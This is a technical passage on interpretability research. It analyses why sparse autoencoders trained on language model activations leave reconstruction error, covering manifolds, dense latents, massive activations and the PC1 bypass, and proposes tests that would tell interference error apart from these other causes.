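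In Engels and colleagues' split of SAE error into linear and nonlinear parts, tiling error would be almost entirely nonlinear. When latents are evenly spaced on a circle and one is active, the $R^2$ of the best linear prediction of the error equals the FVU, so with eight latents a linear map predicts only 5 percent of the error. Manifolds are therefore a possible source of the nonlinear error. But if an SAE kept adding tiles as it grew, this error would shrink quickly, roughly as $1/n^2$ for $n$ latents on a circle. In two middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear error stays flat as the SAE grows, which fits better with manifolds that have stopped gaining latents and have too few active ones. That would also fit the error's decrease at a higher L0.

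This error would remain even if every manifold had its own orthogonal subspace, so it isn't interference error. Michaud and colleagues' model assumes such subspaces.

Manifolds could cause much more error if they extended through many dimensions. Michaud and colleagues mention the possibility of "ripples", where a feature with only one or two degrees of freedom bends through many dimensions, and say they don't know how SAEs would handle it. If such a curve filled 50 dimensions evenly, an SAE with an L0 of 60 would need about 50 of its 60 active latents to capture this one feature fully. Tiling the curve would need fewer active latents but many more tiles to follow every bend.

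## Dense signals that a sparse code cannot afford

A signal that varies independently in hundreds of directions needs hundreds of active latents at a time. Latents can't tile such a signal, though enough of them can tile a single curve through many dimensions. Other dense signals, such as the token's position in the text, occupy only one or two directions but need an active latent on nearly every token.

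### Gaussian variation in 2,304 dimensions

The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. Suppose that one part of the activation is isotropic Gaussian, so that its coordinates in any orthonormal basis are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The code may keep 60 coordinates per input. Sixty coordinates chosen in advance would hold 2.6 percent of the squared length, and choosing the 60 largest on each input does better. Let $Z$ be a standard normal variable with density $\phi$, and let $t$ be the value that $|Z|$ exceeds with probability $60/2304$, which is about 2.23. The 60 largest coordinates then hold a share of

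$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z^2\,\mathbf{1}[|Z|>t]\big] = 2t\,\phi(t) + \frac{60}{2304} \approx 0.149 + 0.026 = 0.175 .$$

The other 82.5 percent stays in the residual. Capturing half of the squared length would take 286 active latents, and capturing 90 percent would take about 1,025.

Ma and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for TopK. As in their L1 theorem, an ideal orthonormal dictionary encodes a stable component plus a Gaussian one, which has an expected squared length of $b^2$ spread evenly over $r$ directions. TopK keeps the $K$ coordinates of largest magnitude, positive or negative. The squared length $R_K$ that it recovers from the Gaussian component then satisfies

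$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{b^2} \le \frac{K}{r}\,\big(2\ln(2r) + 2\big) .$$

The proof treats every selected coordinate as if it were as large as the largest one, so the bound overestimates the recovered share. For $K = 60$ and $r = 2304$ the bound is 49 percent, almost three times the true share. The theorem is more useful for showing how the recovered share scales with $K$ and $r$. With $K$ fixed, the share goes to zero as $r$ grows, and keeping it constant requires $K$ to grow almost in proportion to $r$.

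TopK keeps the stable component whenever it exceeds the $K$-th largest Gaussian coordinate, which is about $2.23\sigma$ in the example. A stable direction with just over 0.2 percent of the Gaussian part's squared length therefore gets a latent, while most of the Gaussian part does not.

SAEs have many more latents than dimensions, so one might hope that a longer dictionary would help. A counting argument limits how much. Any 60 latents span a subspace of at most 60 dimensions, and 16,384 latents offer about $10^{171}$ such subspaces. With $\kappa = 60/2304$, a standard tail bound gives the probability that a random vector has more than a share $s$ of its squared length in one particular subspace as at most

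$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2304}{2}\left[\kappa \ln\frac{\kappa}{s} + (1-\kappa)\ln\frac{1-\kappa}{1-s}\right]\right) .$$

Multiplied by $10^{171}$, this falls below one at about $s = 0.36$, so no dictionary of that size can capture more than about 36 percent of the Gaussian part with 60 latents, regardless of its training or encoder. A dictionary of a million latents would raise the limit to just under half.

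A real SAE would probably capture much less of the Gaussian part than the limit. If the Gaussian part carried a fifth of the activation's variance, each active latent in the orthonormal code would recover less than 0.06 percent of the total variance. Training would favor using latents for sparse features as long as each one recovered more than that. Nearly all of the Gaussian part would then stay in the residual and add almost 0.2 to the FVU. Making the feature directions orthogonal in a larger space would not change this, so the error isn't interference error.

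### Dense latents in trained SAEs

Some latents in trained SAEs fire on a large fraction of tokens. It was unclear whether these dense latents were artefacts of training, and Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith proposed a penalty to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) later studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

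Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues score each latent $i$ by

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) ,$$

where $e_i$ is its encoder row and $\hat y_i$ its decoder direction. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens. Two near-copies of one latent would also score highly, but scores close to 1 occurred only when both cosines were close to $-1$. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2. It makes sense because a latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a variable that takes both signs.

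To find out whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure, the researchers ran a retraining test at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer:

1. Train a TopK SAE on a billion tokens and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Remove this subspace from the activations and train a new SAE on what is left.
3. As a control, remove the subspace of an equally large set of latents that are not dense, and train a third SAE.

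At both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. The number of dense latents also stabilized early in training. Dense latents therefore arise from something in that subspace rather than from TopK training alone. The test can't identify what that something is, and it covers only the final layer, where dense latents are unusually common.

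Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents from all layers into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | the idea under discussion, which differs from text to text | steering changes the topic as expected in over 75% of cases where it changes |
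| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | over 20% of the encoder row's length in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | the direction of greatest variance | cosine with that direction above 0.75 |

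The evidence that the model uses these signals varies by class, and for one nullspace pair it is causal. The pair's activation closely followed the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and removing the pair's direction changed that entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the rescaling step before the output, so the model apparently controls its confidence through the length of its activation vector.

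One pair of context-binding latents in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along such a direction, a second language model compared the continuation with passages on which the latents had fired. It found the result unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the model reuses one direction for whatever topic is current, although they can't rule out a fixed, abstract meaning that is hard to describe.

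Their classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The principal-component latents also have no clear meaning beyond the direction they reconstruct.

A dense latent can reduce the error considerably, but it uses up the L0 budget. Suppose an antipodal pair of latents covers a Gaussian coordinate, and each latent passes its value through when it exceeds a threshold. If each latent fires on 10 percent of tokens, the pair adds 0.2 to the average L0 and recovers 65 percent of the coordinate's variance. If each fires on 30 percent, the pair adds 0.6 and recovers 96 percent. This is worthwhile for a high-variance direction, but 40 pairs at the higher rate would take up 24 of the 60 active latents in a typical SAE, leaving 36 for everything else. A penalty on dense latents would free that part of the budget, but the SAE would then have to leave the dense directions in the residual or divide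 them among sparser latents.

### One direction with most of the variance

In many language models, a single direction has far more variance than all the others together. This variance comes from massive activations, extremely large values that early feedforward layers write into a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Later attention layers attend to these tokens when no other token is relevant. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that in the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, holds between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance. Leaving out the first token lowers this share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but it stays at 99.7 percent in Qwen2.5 7B.

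This makes FVU misleading. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, and "content" means everything outside PC1, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1} .$$

In the experiments, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent. The SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance, but the first principal component (PC1) held 99.89 percent of the total. The SAEs did not explain 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

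The size of the problem varies among published SAEs. The content FVU is only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU in the median SAE of each collection for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their reported figures need little correction. The ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Qwen Scope, a collection for Alibaba's models. Qwen Scope's ratio falls to about 1.03 after removing the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme norms, which were also removed in its training. Normalising each activation also lowers the ratio, which for the same GPT-2 dictionary is 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

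### Passing that direction around the SAE

If a single direction is this predictable, the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct it. The researchers subtracted the PC1 component from every activation, trained an SAE on the remainder, and added the exact component back to the output. They call this a bypass. All the SAEs in the comparison were TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as activation dimensions.

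| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.7% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
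| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.8% |

In every model except Qwen2.5, at least 95 percent of the content error remains after the bypass. The bypass improves the model's predictions somewhat more than it reduces this error. It removes 44 percent of the loss that the SAE adds in Qwen2.5 and between 1 and 11 percent in the other models.

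The small gains make sense given how many active latents PC1 had taken up. On the few tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 were partly aligned with PC1, which left almost none to represent the content. On ordinary tokens, which make up 97 to 99 percent of the total, the number was 2.9 in GPT-2 and 1.3 in Pythia 1.4B, but 27 in Qwen2.5.

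We can check this explanation for GPT-2 by estimating how much one more active latent lowers the content FVU. In a separate set of runs, the content FVU was 18.3 percent with 32 active latents, 14.9 percent with 64 and 11.3 percent with 128. Near 64, each additional active latent therefore lowers it by about 0.08 percentage points, so freeing 2.9 latents should lower it by about 0.23 points. The bypass lowered it by 0.31 points, which is reasonably close.

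The bypass also has one more coefficient than the ordinary SAE, because it carries PC1 separately. With 63 active latents plus PC1, to match the ordinary SAE's number of coefficients, it kept 68 to 80 percent of its advantage in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99 percent in Qwen2.5. Whitening, which rescales all directions towards equal variance before training, reduced Qwen2.5's content error by 39 percent, compared with 38 percent for the bypass at the same number of coefficients. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value.

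These SAEs were narrow and saw only 5 million different tokens, so some of the remaining error comes from missing features and short training. Doubling the SAE width for GPT-2 lowered the content FVU from 14.9 to 13.1 percent.

The figures still limit how much of the content can be isotropic noise. If the content of Gemma 2 2B were entirely isotropic, keeping the 64 largest coordinates on each token would leave 82 percent of its variance unexplained. Keeping the 64 largest principal-component coordinates actually leaves 43 percent, and the SAE leaves 21 percent. By the counting argument above, an SAE of this size can capture at most about 36 percent of an isotropic Gaussian part, so such a part can hold at most 32 percent of the content variance. This limit does not rule out the dense explanation, because an isotropic part with 21 percent of the variance could produce the whole error. The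 earlier finding that SAE errors do more damage than random vectors of the same size is better evidence against evenly spread noise.

### Why training runs disagree about PC1

PC1 itself is well defined, but latents can combine to produce it in many ways. Let $v$ be its direction and $u$ any perpendicular unit vector. Two latents with the directions

$$\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

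reconstruct $a\,v$ exactly if each has the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, because their components along $u$ cancel. Any $\theta$ below 90 degrees and any $u$ will do, and TopK training has no reason to prefer one choice. The models in the study had between 38 and 106 such partly aligned latents, about 1 percent of the live ones, and at most 2.6 percent of them had a counterpart in another run.

These paired latents matter more than their number suggests because researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set one to zero. Removing one latent of a pair leaves an error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which at $\theta = 80$ degrees is about eight times the squared length of the signal. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

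The disagreement between runs adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. In GPT-2, a penalty on the latents' values favoured directions closer to PC1 and raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6 to 95 percent, while the content FVU fell only from 13.94 to 13.87 percent. Initializing one latent along PC1 also improved agreement between runs, but the content FVU rose from 14.9 to 16.5 percent. With the bypass, agreement on the top 50 rose to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models, but agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Massive activations therefore explain why the latents that look most important are unstable, but not why so many other latents are unstable too.

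### Wider side channels

The bypass is the smallest member of a family of sparse-plus-dense models. If $P$ projects onto a subspace of $r$ dimensions, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = Px + \mathrm{SAE}(x - Px) .$$

The part of the activation inside the subspace is reconstructed exactly, using $r$ numbers per token that don't count towards L0. A larger $r$ removes more error from the residual but leaves more of the activation unexplained by latents.

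In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) choose the subspace by its influence on the output rather than by variance. They average the Jacobian of the final layer's activations with respect to an earlier layer's over many texts. Its singular vectors give directions at the earlier layer, ranked by how strongly a small change along each one affects the final layer. For Gemma 2 2B, they call the top 1,536 directions live and the other 768 quiet, and they train an SAE on the live part alone. The quiet directions are not necessarily dense, and Noroozi and colleagues warn that they may still matter in particular contexts.

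They measured the share of the model's loss that reconstructions at layers 12 and 20 recovered, on a lenient scale where zeroing the activation scores 0.

| What replaces the activation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| SAE trained on the whole activation | 97–99% |
| exact live part, no quiet part | 92–95% |
| SAE reconstruction of the live part, no quiet part | 89–94% |
| SAE reconstruction of the live part plus exact quiet part | 99% |

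Quiet directions clearly matter in aggregate, since dropping them causes a shortfall of 5 to 8 percent even when the live part is exact. At layer 20, restoring them exactly leaves a shortfall of about 1 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for an ordinary SAE. However, a third of the activation's dimensions then pass through unexplained.

The reconstruction errors don't show whether the quiet part is hard for an SAE to reconstruct. The SAEs left 14 to 21 percent of the live part's variance unexplained, compared with 8 to 14 percent for SAEs trained on the whole activation. The live part could be harder to reconstruct, but removing the quiet directions would also raise the FVU, as removing PC1 does, if they contain a lot of variance that SAEs reconstruct easily.

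### Many weak features that look like one dense signal

A remainder that looks dense could be the sum of many weak sparse features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are noisy mixtures of this sort, and say that telling them apart from true dense features is still an open problem.

The distribution of activations may not help. Suppose that a model has a million weak features of equal strength with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and that 1,000 of them are active on each token. Along any fixed direction, their sum is close to a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of the departure from one, is about $3/1000$ in an arbitrary direction. Along the direction of one of the features it rises by only

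$$\frac{2304^2}{1000 \times 10^6} \approx 0.005 .$$

Engels and colleagues tested their regressions on 97,000 tokens. With that many tokens, the sampling error of this measure is about 0.016, so the features would be undetectable even to someone who knew where to look.

A better decoder could not be expected to find these features either. Compressed sensing guarantees recovery only when the number of dimensions is at least on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$, which is about 6,900 for these features. Up to constant factors, 2,304 dimensions would be enough for about 280 active features, which is still too many for an SAE with 60 active latents. If the features had equal strength and orthogonal directions, 60 of the 280 would hold only 21 percent of the squared length, little more than the 17.5 percent for Gaussian variation. At a fixed L0, an SAE would therefore leave most of the signal in the residual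 under either explanation.

Whether the error from so many active features counts as interference error depends on the SAE. With an L0 of 60, giving the features orthogonal directions wouldn't help much, because far too few latents would still be active. With an L0 of 1,000 and a latent for every feature, an SAE could reconstruct the orthogonal version exactly. In the original space, crosstalk would be about two thirds as large as the signal, so a one-pass encoder would often activate the wrong latents, and the extra error would be interference error.

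The evidence is mixed for the dense latents that SAEs learn. The alphabet latents fit the objection fairly well. Layer 25 has both a latent that promotes a broad set of tokens beginning with "c" and a much sparser one for tokens beginning with "cu", so the dense latent may partly substitute for many narrower features. The retraining test doesn't favor either side, because removing a subspace removes any weak features in it as well as a dense one.

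Position and entropy latents are harder to explain as sums of many weak, unrelated features, because each follows one quantity that has a value on every token. The densest latents also span a small subspace that stays much the same from layer 10 to layer 22, which we would not expect from a sum of weak features with random directions. The subspace argument doesn't apply to variation spread over the rest of the activation space, which could still be either Gaussian noise or a very large number of weak features.

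## Observations that would tell these causes from interference

Any of the causes could produce a given FVU, but changing the SAE helps distinguish them because they respond differently. The table below gives the expected effect of six changes or comparisons on the error from each cause, assuming no other cause is present. The entries are predictions based on the mechanisms in the earlier sections, not measurements.

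| Cause | Widen at fixed L0 | Raise L0 | Refit coefficients, active set fixed | Solve for the code | Add a low-rank dense channel | Compare residuals of two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | flat or slightly up | falls | falls | falls most | nearly flat | agree in part |
| Shrinkage | flat | falls with the penalty | nearly vanishes | nearly vanishes | nearly flat | agree |
| Missing or dead latents | falls slowly | small fall | nearly flat | small fall | nearly flat | agree on features that both runs miss |
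| Weak encoder, without feature overlap | flat or slightly up | falls | falls | falls most | nearly flat | agree in part |
| Manifolds | falls while they gain latents | falls sharply | flat | small fall | falls for common manifolds | mostly disagree |
| Nonlinear features (onion code) | flat | falls | flat | flat | nearly flat | agree |
| Dense signals | nearly flat | falls slowly | nearly flat | small fall | vanishes if low-rank | mostly agree |

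### Why the causes respond differently

Widening the autoencoder mainly reduces the error from missing latents. It doesn't change the size of the crosstalk, but it adds latents that crosstalk can falsely activate, so interference can get slightly worse. Widening also does little to reduce error if most of the new latents die, or if manifolds have stopped gaining latents.

Raising L0 is the least informative change because it lowers nearly every kind of error, but how fast the error falls is more useful. When an SAE reconstructs a circle with one active latent, the error disappears once the SAE can activate a suitable second one, whereas capturing half of the Gaussian signal in 2,304 dimensions took 286 active latents. Raising L0 in an L1 SAE means lowering the penalty, which also reduces shrinkage.

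Refitting corrects the values of the latents that the encoder selected, and solving for the code can also replace those latents. The difference between the two improvements measures how much error comes from selecting the wrong latents. Refitting doesn't reduce the error for a circle with one active latent, because that latent already has its best value. Solving lowers the error slightly even when the encoder contributes none of it, because it fits some of the remaining error by chance.

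Engels and colleagues suggest adding low-rank dense side channels to SAEs, because some subspaces seem hard for SAEs to learn. But a channel of $r$ dimensions removes a share $r/d$ of any error spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, whatever caused it, so the right control is a random channel of the same rank. The PC1 bypass is the rank-one version of this experiment, and it made a large difference in only one model.

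The last column compares residual vectors, not dictionaries. Define the agreement of two runs as the average dot product of their residuals on the same input, divided by the average squared length of a residual. Suppose that one component of the activation has no preferred direction within its subspace, and that each run places its latents there at random and gives them their best values. Averaged over runs, the residual is then the component multiplied by its own FVU. For two independent runs this gives

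$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{FVU}^2}{\mathrm{FVU}} = \mathrm{FVU} .$$

The agreement between the two runs' residuals is 5 percent for a circle with eight latents, one of them active, about 82 percent for the Gaussian signal when each run keeps 60 coordinates in its own basis, and 100 percent for an orthogonal feature that both runs miss. Averaging the two reconstructions would nearly halve the error on the circle but hardly reduce the error from the missing feature. This comparison is only a proposal. The existing evidence that the same tokens are hard for SAEs of different widths concerns the size of the residual, not its direction.

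Interference and a weak encoder have the same entries in all six columns. This is expected because a one-pass encoder has trouble with overlapping latents whether the overlap comes from the network's features or from the SAE's own dictionary. Telling them apart requires tests that measure or change the overlap.

### Does error rise with the overlap of active features?

If interference causes much of the error, inputs whose active features overlap more should have larger errors. For an input with active latents $S$, values $z_i$ and decoder directions $\hat y_i$, a simple measure of expected crosstalk is

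$$c_j = \sum_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} z_i\,(\hat y_i \cdot \hat y_j), \qquad Q(x) = \sum_{j \in S} c_j^2 .$$

The proposed test compares inputs with the same L0 and similar norms, and checks whether their squared error rises with $Q$.

$Q$ should vary enough for an effect to be detectable. For $k$ equally strong latents with random directions, the standard deviation of $Q$ is about $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ of its mean, or 25 percent at $k = 34$. If crosstalk caused all the error, an input one standard deviation above average in $Q$ would have about 25 percent more error than average. If it caused a tenth of the error, the difference would be 2.5 percent. With 97,000 tokens, this smaller effect would be about eight standard errors from zero, even if the error from all other sources had a standard deviation as large as the average error.

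Matching inputs on their norm could remove part of the effect. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues write the squared norm of a weighted sum of features in terms of the Gram matrix, the table of all dot products between their directions. For a reconstruction without its bias, this gives

$$\lVert \hat x\rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i z_j\,(\hat y_i \cdot \hat y_j) .$$

Positive overlaps make the vector longer, so matching inputs on norm also partly matches their overlaps. When directions are random, $Q$ is nearly uncorrelated with the signed sum of the overlaps because it squares the crosstalk. With real latents, it would be safer to also match on $\sum_i z_i^2$ and check whether the answer changes.

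A few nearly parallel latents could also dominate $Q$. If eight latents tile a circle, neighbouring latents have an overlap of 0.71, and in 768 dimensions one such pair contributes as much to $Q$ as about 380 typical pairs of random directions. Error would then rise with $Q$ because the SAE handles manifolds or split features badly. Repeating the test without the most similar pairs would check for this.

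No study discussed here has run this test, but Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured a related quantity. Their effective interference between two latents is

$$I_{ij} = (\hat y_i \cdot \hat y_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] .$$

The expected product of two latents' values is zero if they never fire together, however much their directions overlap. It can be split into how often both latents fire and how large the product is when they do, which distinguishes frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones.

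The experiment used TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the absolute values of the cross-terms added up to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's squared length. After positive and negative terms cancelled, the net sum was positive, at 15 to 25 percent of the squared length.

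With random directions in the model's 768 dimensions and exponentially distributed latent values, the cross-terms would add up to about 56 percent, so the combined figure is not unusually high. But their net contribution would be close to zero, so the positive remainder needs an explanation. It may come from a component that many latents share, such as the average activation.

Costa and Tolooshams also point out that a cross-term's sign doesn't determine whether it helps or harms reconstruction. An SAE could have large cross-terms and no error at all, so their figures are not estimates of interference error.

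Overlap can even be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) treats interference as noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. But if the features are so strongly correlated that the rank of their covariance matrix is no higher than the number of dimensions, interference can be proportional to the signal. For example, if two features always occur together at equal strength $w$ and have an overlap of 0.5, each dot product is $1.5\,w$, and multiplying it by two thirds gives the correct coefficient, $w$. A flat relation between $Q$ and error might therefore mean that the network's overlaps are where they do no harm.

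### Do coefficient errors follow the predicted crosstalk?

Refitting makes it possible to test the mechanism more directly. Let $q_j$ be latent $j$'s encoder row and $b_j$ its bias. Let $z_j$ be the value from the encoder, $z_j^*$ the value after refitting with the same active set, and $e^*$ the residual after refitting. Leaving out the decoder bias, substituting $x = \sum_i z_i^*\,\hat y_i + e^*$ into the encoder gives

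$$z_j - z_j^* = \underbrace{(q_j \cdot \hat y_j - 1)\,z_j^*}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} (q_j \cdot \hat y_i)\,z_i^*}_{\text{crosstalk}} + \underbrace{b_j}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{q_j \cdot e^*}_{\text{leakage}} .$$

This adapts an identity that Costa and Tolooshams derive for the encoder's own values. The leakage term contains the latent's response to everything the active latents cannot represent, including missing features and dense signals.

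In an SAE with tied weights, each encoder row equals the latent's decoder direction, so the gain term is zero. The leakage is also zero if no refitted value has to be cut off at zero, because the refitted residual is then perpendicular to every active latent. The coefficient errors therefore follow the decoder's Gram matrix exactly, apart from the bias. This holds by algebra even if the dictionary has nothing to do with the network's features, so a match would not be evidence for interference. The size of the errors matters instead, and refitting already measures it.

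Costa and Tolooshams used a version of this relation to predict the biases in tied SAEs. If the coefficients are already close to their best values, each latent's bias should cancel the average crosstalk it receives when active. The learned biases closely matched the predictions in all four designs, with an average mismatch of 0.04 to 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK and 0.11 to 0.14 for Matryoshka and JumpReLU. In a variant where each encoder row could change its length but not its direction, the learned lengths followed a similar prediction.

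These results show that trained encoders compensate for average crosstalk between their latents. But a bias is the same on every input, so it can't cancel the variation in crosstalk between inputs, and that variation causes the coefficient errors. Costa and Tolooshams found that the remaining error along the active latents declined during training but did not reach zero.

In ordinary SAEs, which have separate encoder and decoder weights, the decoder's Gram matrix is a poor guide to crosstalk. Latents that often fired strongly together tended to have positively overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder row of one responded very little to the decoder direction of the other. For a fixed active set with a matrix $D_S$ of linearly independent decoder directions, the encoder rows given by $D_S(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}$ would remove this crosstalk. But each active set needs different rows, and the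 SAE has only one encoder. Training seems to reduce crosstalk most for the pairs where it would do the most damage.

The informative test in an ordinary SAE is to compute all four terms on held-out tokens and see which one accounts for most of the variation in $z_j - z_j^*$. This test is still only a proposal. If crosstalk dominates, the active latents interfere with one another. If leakage dominates, the coefficient errors come mainly from parts of the activation that have no active latent. Leakage from a missing linear feature would still count as interference under the working definition, because orthogonal directions would stop it, but leakage from a dense signal would not.

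The same idea applies to latents that shouldn't be active at all. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes how a better encoder would handle them by explaining away, which means giving less weight to the evidence for a feature when other active features already account for it. Suppose an encoder activates a latent that a solver then drops. If crosstalk caused the false activation, the remaining latents should account for most of its reading. If they don't, the latent was probably responding to a missing feature or a dense signal.

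The activation function also determines how much error false activations cause. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses inputs so sparse that two features are almost never active at once, and gives the SAE the true dictionary. With a ReLU and no bias, every latent that overlaps positively with the active feature also fires, which causes reconstruction error. A TopK or JumpReLU function can remove these extra activations and reconstruct the input exactly. Comparing activation functions on the same frozen dictionary could therefore show how much of an ordinary ReLU SAE's error comes from weak false activations.

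### Does error fall in an orthogonal copy?

The working definition of interference error calls for an orthogonal copy of the network's true features. A trained SAE allows an approximate version:

1. Run a trained SAE on ordinary text and record the value of every latent on every token.
2. Use these values to build activations $\sum_i z_i\,\hat y_i$ in the original space, and a second set $\sum_i z_i\,u_i$ in which the $u_i$ are orthogonal.
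3. Train new SAEs of the same design, width and L0 on each set, with fewer latents than the original SAE if the copy should also include missing features.
4. Subtract the FVU on the orthogonal set from the FVU on the original one.

With 16,384 recorded latents, the orthogonal space needs 16,384 dimensions, so the new SAE would have about seven times as many weights as an SAE of the same width for Gemma 2 2B. This would take a lot of compute but is possible. Engels and colleagues already used SAE reconstructions as activations with known features in their noise experiment, but the comparison with an orthogonal copy is only a proposal.

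A third set of activations, with random directions in the original number of dimensions, would also be useful. All three sets would have the same latent values, and so the same co-occurrences and strengths. Any difference in results between the original and random directions would show whether the network arranges its features to limit crosstalk or to use it. Random directions shouldn't replace the original ones, because the random-vector check by Engels and colleagues failed in a way real latents did not.

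The copy contains only what the first SAE learned, so it leaves out the features that SAE missed, dense signals, and the crosstalk that both produce. It also contains every mistake in the dictionary, including features split into several similar latents. Making those latents orthogonal would remove overlap that the network never had.

SynthSAEBench avoids this problem because its features are known. Its experiment with 256 to 1,536 dimensions is the closest existing version of the orthogonal test, and a rough extrapolation might complete it. If interference error is proportional to $1/d$, as it is when the encoder picks the right latents but uses plain dot products, then the interference error at the standard 768 dimensions is

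$$0.4 \times \big(\mathrm{FVU}_{256} - \mathrm{FVU}_{1536}\big) .$$

Such an estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. As the number of dimensions falls, false activations become more common much faster than $1/d$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained for longer with more dimensions, from about 100 million samples at 256 dimensions to about 300 million at 1,536, to compensate for the larger number of SAE weights. If this adjustment was too strong or too weak, it would also affect the difference in FVU.

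Another approach is to change the overlaps in a real language model. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 20, adding a penalty on the squared overlaps between decoder directions. They then froze the decoder, placed the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. Stronger penalties reduced the overlaps but did not significantly change accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems.

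The penalty on overlap between latents was meant to let one feature be changed without disturbing others, for example by replacing a first name in a mathematics problem while the model still solved it. Recording the FVU at each penalty strength could also test for interference error. But the penalty could remove only a small part of the overlap. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap can't be lower than 0.0205, and random directions already have a typical overlap of 0.0208. The penalty can separate latents that are more similar than random ones, but the crosstalk from having more features than dimensions would remain.

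### Overlaps from a wrong dictionary

Nearly all of these tests measure overlaps between an SAE's decoder directions, which may not be the network's features. The paired latents that reconstruct PC1 are an extreme example. If both directions lie at an angle $\theta$ from PC1, their overlap is $\cos 2\theta$, which can take any value between $-1$ and $1$. But the signal has only one direction, so there is no interference between features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also proves that two SAEs can reconstruct such a signal perfectly even when every active direction in one is almost perpendicular to every active direction in the other.

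The overlap between decoder directions also depends on the sparsity chosen for the SAE. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated their toy experiment with 50 features in 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped. The average similarity between decoder directions was close to its lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true L0. At other values, the SAE mixed features and its latents overlapped more. If most language-model SAEs have too low an L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect, tests based on decoder overlaps will overestimate the overlap between the network's features.

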